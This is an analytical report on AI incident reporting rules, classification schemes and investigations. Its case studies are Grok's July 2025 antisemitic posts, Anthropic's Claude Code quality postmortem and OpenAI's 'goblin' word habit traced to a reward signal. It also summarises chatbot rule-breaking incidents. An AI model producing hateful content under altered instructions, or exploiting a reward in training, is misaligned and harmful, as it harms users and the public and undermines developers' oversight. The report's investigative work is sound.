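Gomez and colleagues use these cases to identify four weaknesses in current laws. Most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, even for events such as the theft of a model, where the harm may come later and where the developer can't see it. The laws treat each incident separately. It is hard to tell from developers' data whether some thresholds, such as a breach of fundamental-rights law, have been met. Finally, the rules are written for incidents with a beginning and an end, but some harms continue at a low level among many users.

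The test shows how criteria can miss incidents, but not how often they do. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the ten cases and applied the criteria to them. It did not measure how many trivial incidents would meet the criteria.

### How much should be mandatory

Many policy experts want companies to report more than serious, confirmed harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only after mass casualties, the government will learn little from them that it wouldn't learn from the news. They would require reports of the most worrying events, such as loss of control or the theft of a model, even when nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues add that developers are usually the first to see a hazard but have the least incentive to disclose it. Voluntary reporting is a weak substitute, partly because a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one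 that stays silent, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

Companies can apply a narrower reporting duty more consistently, and authorities can concentrate on the worst cases. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave governments less informed. A very broad trigger could also become meaningless. Gomez and colleagues note that if a harm is continuous and worldwide, a rule that requires escalation whenever that harm is present will always apply.

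Reviewers' time is probably the strongest objection to reporting every near miss separately. If the pharmacy chain reported each of its 1,300 conversations with an empty leaflet lookup, and each report took 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 433 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks. A quarterly report with the total, the dates and a sample of 30 conversations would take a day or two to review and would show the pattern more clearly.

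This makes summary reports the best option for most near misses and minor harms. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports, which companies could combine and make anonymous. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal level for each continuing harm and requiring a report when the rate rises well above it, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first need to agree on what to count. EU rules already require financial firms to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause. Neither periodic reports nor agreed thresholds would reveal an incident the company itself missed. For example, outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the posts on the German wiki.

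Hennis points out that developers who sign the code of practice must take near misses into account when they identify risks and reassess their safety frameworks, but they don't have to report each one. How much authorities learn about near misses therefore depends on what each developer records and chooses to disclose.

### Filing before the cause is known

The EU rules allow a company to report early and add the findings later. Under Article 73, the provider may submit an incomplete first report and follow it with a complete one. Under the code, the first report must describe the chain of events, but the root cause analysis can wait for the final report. Hennis also quotes the code's statement that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which may reassure a company worried about liability but does not prevent a lawsuit.

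An early report should state what the evidence establishes, say that the model probably contributed, and list what remains unknown. In the pharmacy case, the developer could write:

> On 3 November, an assistant that a pharmacy chain runs on our model told a customer that a painkiller was safe with her other medicines. She later needed hospital treatment for internal bleeding. It is reasonably likely that the answer contributed. The assistant's search for the medicine's leaflet returned nothing, and a stored note about her medicines was out of date. We do not yet know how much either problem affected the answer, or whether the model would have given the same answer without them. The chain has switched off advice on medicines and saved a copy of the system. We will send an update by 10 December.

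The draft avoids "caused by" and "root cause", and it doesn't call the customer's vague question an error. It also describes the shutdown as a way to limit harm. Saying that the chain had "fixed the faulty lookup" might lead readers to assume that the lookup was the cause.

The company can be more definite about its response. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said of the wiki report that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. A developer can start gathering this information while the investigation continues.

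Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An engineer who rewrites the system prompt to see whether the error disappears could break this rule, but working on a saved copy avoids the problem.

The company should also state in its first report what information is missing. The AI Act permits incomplete first reports, but the AI Office can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests. When new evidence contradicts an earlier statement, the next update should quote that statement and correct it.

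## Recording and classifying an incident with several causes

A company that sends an authority several reports about an incident over a few months needs to base them on a single record, which it corrects as it learns more. Engineers looking for similar failures and researchers counting incidents will use that record too. The people who run public databases of AI incidents have been working on how to classify them since 2020. Their schemes are a good starting point, but most cover the harm in much more detail than the causes.

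### Schemes for harm and schemes for causes

The AI Incident Database gathers news stories, legal claims and other public accounts of the same event under one incident number. In September 2024 it held more than 750 incidents based on over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

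The table compares those taxonomies with two schemes for incident reports. CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Room for several causes |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Tangible and intangible harm | Not its purpose |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Risks and harms, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains | No, though some subdomains describe causes |
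| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release | Only if the coder fills it in once per factor |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's goal, its methods and the technical causes of failure | Yes |
| OECD's 29 criteria | Mostly harm and setting | Yes, but largely in optional questions |
| CSET's proposed report components | Harm, causes, technical details and response | Yes, with technical and other factors separate |

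Even the harm in an incident can be hard to classify. CSET's taxonomy counts harm as tangible only if it involves observable injury, loss or damage, whereas intangible harm often depends on social norms. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between coders but did not end it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes GMF, the database's main scheme for causes. A coder first records the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always make clear. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to infer which methods the system probably used, and from those the likely technical causes. The coder marks each label as "known" or "potential" and attaches the supporting passage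 and their reasoning. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also ties its labels to supporting text, which makes them easy to check. With GMF's lookup, a wrong guess about an early incident can spread to later ones. GMF covers only technical failures, so it has no label for the pharmacy chain's decision to release its assistant after 200 test questions.

The MIT causal taxonomy covers more than technical failures, but a single set of answers doesn't fit an incident with several causes. At the pharmacy, for example, the developer's reward signal took effect before release and the leaflet lookup failed after it. The MIT domain taxonomy has a different problem because it mixes causes with outputs. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses very similar subdomains. About 19.8% of its incidents fall under "lack of capability or robustness", which describes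 why a system failed, and 11.1% fall under "false or misleading information", which describes what it produced. The pharmacy's wrong answer fits both labels, so the percentages depend partly on which one coders prefer.

Incident reporting schemes cover causes more directly. Perset and colleagues selected the OECD's 29 criteria from 88 candidates and made seven mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter, the supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version are optional, as are the questions about training data, the model and interactions between AI systems. No criterion covers the system prompt, the scaffolding or the context, although a reporter can describe them in the open text.

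*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) presents CSET's proposed components for a mandatory reporting system. One field, the "mechanism of harm", would capture "all plausible contributing factors". It would record technical factors, such as system failures, separately from others, such as misuse or weak governance, partly to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm. But some factors belong in both groups. The pharmacy's sixty-word limit, for example, is both a technical setting and a management decision.

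### What a single cause leaves out

Paeth and colleagues give an example of incidents that are hard to tell apart in a database. In one, a Tesla that was allegedly driving itself braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up. In another, Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. The causes may be quite different, but reports of such events often lack the technical details that would distinguish them, so people group them together.

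A form with room for only one cause could group the tunnel crash with the moon error even after investigators had explained both. Suppose they find that the crash involved a false obstacle warning, an inattentive driver and cars following too closely, while the moon error came from a gap in the training images. If the form offers only "driver-assistance failure", both incidents will still have that label. An engineer searching the records for incidents that better training images might have prevented will find both or neither.

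In Pittaras and McGregor's first results, PhD-level researchers and engineers coded 41 incidents and assigned each an average of 3.78 technical causes, or about 155 in all. A form that allowed only one cause per incident would have kept 41 of these and dropped nearly three quarters.

Some of the dropped labels would have been wrong, however. Across goals, methods and causes, 51% of the labels were only "potential". If the goals were all known, the share for methods and causes alone would be about 61%. A longer list of causes is an improvement only if the record gives a confidence level for each one.

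### RealHarm: public failures of chatbots

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied failures of chatbots and similar text systems. They reviewed over 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and kept 68 harmful conversations. Each conversation needed credible evidence, such as screenshots or a reliable news report, and all or much of its text had to be public. The conversation also had to be capable of harming the company that deployed the system.

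Misinformation and fabrication was the most common hazard, at more than a third of the incidents. Replies that did not fit the conversation accounted for about 10%, as did users getting a chatbot to break its operating rules. The rule-breaking cases tended to have worse consequences for the company.

The main harm to the company was reputational in 87% of incidents and legal in just over 10%. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. In one of them, an error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Companies made no operational change after 69% of incidents, patched the system after 19% and shut it down after 12%.

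The researchers included only incidents that had become public, so it is not surprising that reputational damage was the most common harm. When an incident caused several kinds of harm, they recorded only the one most critical for the business, so the pharmacy customer's internal bleeding would probably be recorded as "legal liability".

RealHarm attributes 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws. These figures add up to 100%, so each incident apparently has only one recorded cause. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that the limitations of language models are the main risk for deployers. In the study of production incidents described earlier, however, most failures arose outside text generation.

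That study included only complex systems, which explains part of the difference. The evidence available to the coders probably matters too, because a published conversation shows what the model said but seldom shows a failed lookup or a changed setting. The choice of label also matters. If a user talks a chatbot into promising a free product, a coder could reasonably label the cause as either abuse or a model flaw.

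The conversations may be more useful than the labels, because other people can test safeguards on them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the 68 harmful conversations and none of the corrected versions the researchers wrote for comparison. GPT-4o, working from RealHarm's list of hazards, flagged 61 of the harmful conversations, with five false alarms. Newer systems may do better on the same test.

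### A record with room for several causes

A usable record consists of a neutral narrative, a timeline, a list of factors, the links between them, a description of the harm and a revision history.

The narrative describes what people could observe. Sidhu and colleagues rightly advise reporters, in their proposed reporting template, to describe the system's behaviour and "avoid causal explanations".

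The timeline needs separate entries for when the behaviour began, when someone noticed it, when it stopped and when the harm ended. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form includes an "end date" without defining it, so one company may give the date of the repair and another the date the harm ended. In their own template, reporters can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

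Each factor needs a layer (such as training, system prompt or context), the evidence, a level of confidence and the party that controls it. The template allows several suspected factors, but it doesn't ask how certain each one is or who could change it. GMF's label "known" is also too broad when the evidence is a company's statement. If a company announces that it found a bug, outsiders know that it said so, but they don't know that it is right. Three labels cover most cases:

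- "Established" means that a public record or independent evidence confirms the point.
- "Company's account" means that it rests only on the word of a party with an interest in the outcome.
- "Inferred" means that an investigator has reasoned from other facts.

It helps to apply these labels twice, once to whether the condition existed and once to whether it contributed. In the pharmacy incident, the log shows that the leaflet lookup returned nothing, but nobody yet knows whether the leaflet would have changed the answer.

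A list of factors without the links between them suggests that each one acted alone. The pharmacy's stale note hid the blood thinner, and the empty lookup left out a leaflet that might have warned about blood thinners anyway. Either failure might have been harmless without the other. Each link needs its own level of confidence, since two real factors may have been unrelated.

The record describes the kind of harm, its severity and the number of people affected. Dixon and Frase would add how many people were exposed, how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can put it right. The revision history lists each change with its date, the reason and the new evidence, and keeps the old wording. Without this history, a later reader can't tell whether investigators rejected an explanation or never considered it.

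### The Grok failure of July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on the social network X. A neutral narrative could read:

On 8 July 2025, Grok responded to posts on X about floods in Texas with posts that praised Adolf Hitler and endorsed violence like the Holocaust. X deleted some of Grok's posts. Grok stopped replying on X that evening, but users could still chat with it privately.

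The first part follows the AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X*, and the detail about private chats comes from Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

For the timeline, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* and KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quote xAI's explanation. PolitiFact gives the date of an earlier change to Grok's instructions, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) gives the time of xAI's first response.

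| Time in 2025 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 July | xAI adds to Grok's public system prompt a line telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Established: public prompt, PolitiFact |
| 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time | An update changes the code that runs before Grok | Company's account |
| 8 July | Grok publishes the posts | Established |
| 8 July, about 3 pm Pacific time | The update ends, if it lasted 16 hours as xAI stated | Calculated from the company's account |
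| 8 July, by 6:08 pm Pacific time | xAI announces that it is removing posts and has acted to block hate speech before Grok posts | Announcement established: Bloomberg Government |
| 8 July, evening | Grok's replies on X stop | Established: Engadget, Storyboard18 |
| 9 July | Elon Musk, xAI's owner, calls Grok "too compliant to user prompts"; Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 | Established: Engadget, PolitiFact |
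| 12 July | xAI publishes its explanation | Established |

The reports of the pause give no time zone. Because 3 pm in California is 6 pm in New York, the pause may have ended the 16 hours, or it may have come several hours later. If it came later, removing the code and stopping the replies were separate steps.

The next table lists the factors.

| Factor | Layer | Did it exist? | Did it contribute? | Controlled by |
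|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "politically incorrect" line | System prompt | Established | Inferred from the timing | xAI |
| Old instructions that the code update brought back, including one to "tell it like it is" | Scaffolding and system prompt | Company's account | Company's account | xAI |
| Extremist posts by users in the text Grok received | Context | Company's account | Company's account | Users wrote the posts; xAI decided what Grok received |
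| The model's readiness to go along with such instructions and posts | Training | Inferred from what it wrote | Unknown | xAI |
| Public release of replies without an effective hate speech filter | Release process | Release established; weak filter inferred | Established that it spread the posts | xAI |

xAI called the code update the "root cause" and described it as "independent of the underlying language model". This may be true in the narrow sense that nobody had changed the model that week. But the model still wrote the posts, and a different model might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions. Outsiders could not easily check, because they did not have the exact text that Grok had received and xAI replaced the model the next day.

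Musk's explanation is also incomplete. Users did provoke some of the replies, but Engadget reports that others contained Nazi references without any prompting.

According to xAI, two of the factors are linked, because the old code made Grok more susceptible to users' posts. The public prompt and the old instructions encouraged similar behaviour and took effect within a few days of each other, so the public evidence is not enough to determine how much each one mattered. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, is dated 6 July. If Grok was already producing antisemitic content by then, an update on the night of 7 July cannot have started it, though it may have made it much worse.

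The same OECD entry lists harm to human rights, psychological harm, reputational harm and harm to the public interest. Its labels for the industry, the people affected and the system's task are useful for searching, but none describes the cause. The number of people who saw the posts should stay "unknown" in the record until someone has evidence for it.

The revision history would have at least two entries. On 9 July, an investigator could have added users' prompts as a factor, based on Musk's remark. On 12 July, the investigator would have added the code update, based on xAI's statement, and kept the earlier entry because both explanations could be partly right. The AI Incident Database invites companies to submit responses that explain the root causes of an incident. These responses are worth attaching to a record as evidence, labeled "company's account".

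### When repeated failures count as one incident

The AI Incident Database's guide for editors treats a report as evidence and an incident as the database's own account of an event. A later article about the same event is usually another report, so the database's *Jewish community* page lists 34 reports of the July posts under a single incident.

Incidents are easier to miscount in the OECD's monitor. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025), an entry from 1 August, mainly concerns Grok's false claims about images from Gaza. But a note on one of its articles classifies Grok's antisemitic posts from July as an AI incident. Anyone who adds up entries or articles about antisemitic content could count the July incident twice.

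Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa in May 2025 and its antisemitic posts should count as two incidents, because their dates and content differ. TechNave's *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sparks controversy with Antisemitic posts* also treats them as separate controversies. But changed instructions played a part in the first and probably in the second, so each record should refer to the other. An investigator who reads both may be more likely to ask how xAI checks changes to Grok's instructions.

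Language models can also repeat one failure thousands of times, and editors can't write up every case. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed that the database treat such repeats as "variants". A variant involves the same system as a known incident, has the same causes and produces similar harm. Each variant gets its own number, so the third variant of incident 1146 would be AIID:1146.3.

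Grouping cases by cause works well when the causes are known, but when there are several, it is unclear how many must match. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant gives two customers the same wrong answer, once after an empty lookup and once because of a stale note. If all the causes must match, these are two incidents, even though the customers had the same experience. A practical approach is to group cases first by system, version and harm, then split the group if the evidence suggests different causes, and record the split in the revision history.

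Software can suggest an initial grouping of reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) tests methods that link a new report to existing incidents whose descriptions have a similar meaning. Since news reports rarely contain technical details, these methods are likely to group events that journalists describe in similar words, even if their causes differ.

Harm that builds up across a population is harder to divide into incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this was one incident or a separate one for each family. A single entry shows the shared cause but hides the scale of the harm, so it should include the number of families affected.

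The missing error message was one shared failure, and it affected 1,300 conversations. If staff find that 26 of these contained a wrong answer and that one customer went to hospital, the pharmacy chain could give four counts. An engineer deciding what to repair needs the number of failures, and someone warning customers needs the number of affected conversations. A regulator probably wants to know how many conversations contained a wrong answer and how many customers went to hospital.

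### What media-based totals can measure

Public counts of AI incidents differ widely. Shaffer Shane wrote in *AI incident reporting* (2024) that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each entry, had about 750 that year. A gap that large reflects the rules for including and grouping events more than how often AI fails.

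News coverage also distorts which incidents people can count. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, observes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. A chatbot that praises Hitler gets 34 reports, while a wrong answer about a painkiller may get none. Another collection, the AIAAIC repository, excludes private failures because its definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), requires that the event "becomes public". The 2025 study acknowledges this bias but treats public incidents as reasonable material for testing classification schemes. This is fair because testing a scheme requires only varied examples, not the representative sample needed to estimate frequency.

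Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret because more people use AI each year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents with an index of usage and finds that usage is rising substantially faster. This could mean that each use has become safer, but the incident index combines actual harms, attempts that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits, and new reporting habits or laws can change any of these. The paper presents its finding as directional, not definitive.

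A deployer can do better with its own data because it knows how many conversations took place. At the pharmacy chain, the 26 wrong answers are about 0.07% of the 40,000 conversations about medicines, but 2% of the 1,300 in which the lookup failed. To judge how much the failed lookup mattered, the chain would also need to check a sample of the other 38,700 conversations for wrong answers.

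## Separating changes that overlap in time

When a company makes several changes to a product within a few weeks, any of them may have contributed to a failure. Users notice only that the product has become worse, so their complaints seldom point to one change. Investigators can often separate their effects by comparing dates, checking which users each change reached, and undoing one change at a time. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an investigation that used these methods, Anthropic into a decline in its coding agent and OpenAI into its models' overuse of the word "goblin".

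### Dates, user groups and rollbacks

Investigators first need a list of every change, with its start, its end and the traffic it reached. Release notes can omit some changes, so the list should also cover prompt edits, server settings, experiments on a share of users, and changes in how requests reach the servers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lists 36 changes for 16 April but omits an instruction telling the model to write less, which Anthropic added to the system prompt that day and later blamed for worse code.

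It should also include changes that spread an existing fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company balanced load between servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary change. An investigator looking for a new fault near that date would have found two, from 25 and 26 August, and could easily have blamed them for the whole jump.

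The next step is to divide the traffic, because a change cannot have directly harmed users it never reached. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI did this after complaints about Codex, the company's coding agent. The team trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. Some older hardware looked slightly worse, and tests on each type of hardware supported this, so the team stopped using that hardware.

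An incident's measured size can depend on whether investigators count requests or people. Anthropic's routing error never affected more than 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Engineers can undo the overlapping changes one at a time and measure the failure rate after each. Undoing several at once may protect users sooner, but it doesn't show which one mattered. But if two lines in a system prompt both ask for short answers, removing either one may have little effect because the other still applies, so both will look harmless unless engineers also test removing them together.

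Undoing a change can also expose an older fault. In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround from December 2024 because its engineers believed they had solved the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes caused completely wrong results when the system picked the most likely next tokens. If rollbacks leave the cause unclear, investigators can run controlled tests on edited transcripts.

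### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting affects how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default, and many found the product less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

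On 26 March, the company released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour or more of inactivity. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

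The same bug probably caused a second kind of complaint. After the deletions, the servers could no longer reuse their stored copy of the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. An investigator who sorted complaints only by symptom would have separated those about forgetfulness from those about usage limits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

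Anthropic added the brevity instruction on 16 April and removed it on 20 April. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail.

The table shows what users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would have experienced, depending on their effort setting and on whether they returned to sessions after an hour or more. "High effort" means the user had chosen that setting. On the days of the repairs (7, 10 and 20 April), a user could have had either the repaired or the unrepaired version.

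| Period in 2026 | Default effort, new sessions | Default effort, resumed sessions | High effort, new sessions | High effort, resumed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | Lower effort | No fault | No fault |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort | Lower effort and lost reasoning | No fault | Lost reasoning |
| 7–9 April | No fault | Lost reasoning | No fault | Lost reasoning |
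| 10–15 April | No fault | No fault | No fault | No fault |
| 16–19 April | Brevity instruction | Brevity instruction | Brevity instruction | Brevity instruction |

Two programmers could have given opposite accounts of the same week, depending on how they used Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions that he had left for an hour or more. He estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones, so he was much more exposed to the caching bug than someone who started a new session each morning. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

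Overall figures would have hidden the pattern. Suppose resumed sessions made up a tenth of the traffic and the bug raised their failure rate from 10% to 20%. The failure rate for all sessions would rise only from 10% to 11%, which could be mistaken for normal variation. The problem also changed during the investigation, because Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, before two of the three changes existed.

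In the row for 10–15 April, none of the three changes was active, so complaints about sessions on those days need another explanation. Some users may not have installed the new version yet, or may have left a session running on the old code. There may also have been a fault that nobody had identified.

According to the changelog, the version released on 10 April also fixed a different bug, which made some large sessions lose part of the conversation when users resumed them. Both bugs could make the agent seem forgetful, so even a clear fall in complaints after that date would not show which fix had helped.

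The brevity instruction arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. A user who switched to Opus 4.7 that day and got worse code could have blamed either one. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 received the instruction without the new model, so their results are better evidence of the instruction's effect.

### Why internal tests missed the decline

Anthropic's tests showed that lower reasoning effort led to slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company accepted that tradeoff, but it misjudged what users would prefer, which a test of coding ability can't measure.

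The caching bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and many staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One affected how internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

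The brevity instruction passed several weeks of tests. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop that small is hard to detect. Suppose it means three percentage points and the model normally passes 70% of the tasks. If engineers run 500 tasks once with each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, almost as large as the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 3,700 independent runs with each prompt. Comparing the two prompts task by task would reduce that number.

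Anthropic did not publish a margin of error or the number of evaluations it ran. If it ran many, one score could have dropped by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. The company also says that the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might not cause a 3% drop in a different prompt. Removing the line at once was still sensible because doing so had little downside.

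Clean test results also made the complaints easier to dismiss as noise. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The company later said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the repairs possible.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's case was mostly harmless, but its cause was in training and so persisted through several models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues who were checking its verbal habits to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still rare enough that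 nobody was alarmed.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI divided the traffic by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. One option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

To compare Nerdy with everything else, an investigator divides each group's share of mentions by its share of responses. This gives 66.7 ÷ 2.5, or about 26.7, for Nerdy and 33.3 ÷ 97.5, or about 0.34, for all other traffic. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The 26.7 figure alone understates the difference because it compares Nerdy with an average that includes Nerdy.

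A ratio of 78 strongly suggests that the personality was involved, but it doesn't show how. The prompt encouraged whimsy, and people who chose Nerdy may also have asked more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected that something in training was adding to the effect, because the word had become more common from one model to the next.

OpenAI used Codex to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not, which removes differences in topic. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the words. If each dataset were independent and equally likely to favour either kind of response,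 at least 16 of 21 would favour the words only about once in 75 times.

The comparison does not prove that the reward favoured the word itself, because responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. To check this, someone could replace "goblin" with a plainer word in the same responses and score them again. Training would have made the word more common whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness that came with it.

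The remaining third of mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. If every Nerdy user had switched to another personality and seen goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. Some of the remaining mentions were surely legitimate, since people ask about folklore and games. But OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, mentions could have tripled from 1 to 3 in every 100 Nerdy responses and from 1 to 3 in every 7,800 others. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training.

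Reused training data could plausibly have spread the goblin habit beyond the Nerdy prompt. The reward made the model mention goblins in more of the responses it generated during training. OpenAI then used model-generated responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused. A model trained on such examples can pick up the habit even if it never sees the Nerdy prompt.

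OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. But GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause and never launched with Nerdy, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the setting was no longer necessary for the habit. An investigator who had looked only at the 66.7% figure would not have expected the increase.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, always under one system prompt, and then tested them under others. The results depended on the prompt and on earlier training:

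| Training of the Qwen3-4B model | Goblin mentions under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Under one of three other prompts (average) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same three, after goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

After goblin training with no system prompt, further training under a specific prompt raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. The same training had almost no effect under other prompts if the model had not already learned the habit. This fits OpenAI's account, in which reused data could have made the habit general and further Nerdy rewards could then have spread it. However, the experiments show only that this route is possible, because the models were much smaller than OpenAI's and the goblin experiments used fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. OpenAI both removed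 the reward and filtered the training data, so its published results can't show how much each change contributed.

### Common errors

Before closing a case, investigators should check whether the known faults explain who complained, when, and about what. If Anthropic had closed its investigation on 7 April, when it restored the higher reasoning effort, the caching bug would have continued.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes two unresolved user reports. Some users said the agent passed tasks to Haiku, a smaller model, more often than they expected, which the postmortem does not discuss. Another user reported finding the brevity instruction in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. Neither report establishes a further fault, but someone with access to the logs could check both quickly.

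Investigators also mistake coincidence in time for cause. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a GitHub user had Claude analyse the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The analysis linked worse coding to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, which took effect between 5 and 12 March. It also cited an independent report of the decline on 8 March, the day the share of reasoning that was hidden passed half.

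The audit's own figures contradict this explanation. The agent read 6.3 files for every edit it made in the week of 2 February, but only 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before any reasoning was hidden. The work had also changed, because the user ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and five to ten or more in early March. A script caught 173 unwanted phrases, such as excuses for stopping early, after 8 March and none before. But the user wrote the script in response to those phrases, so they may have gone uncounted before then.

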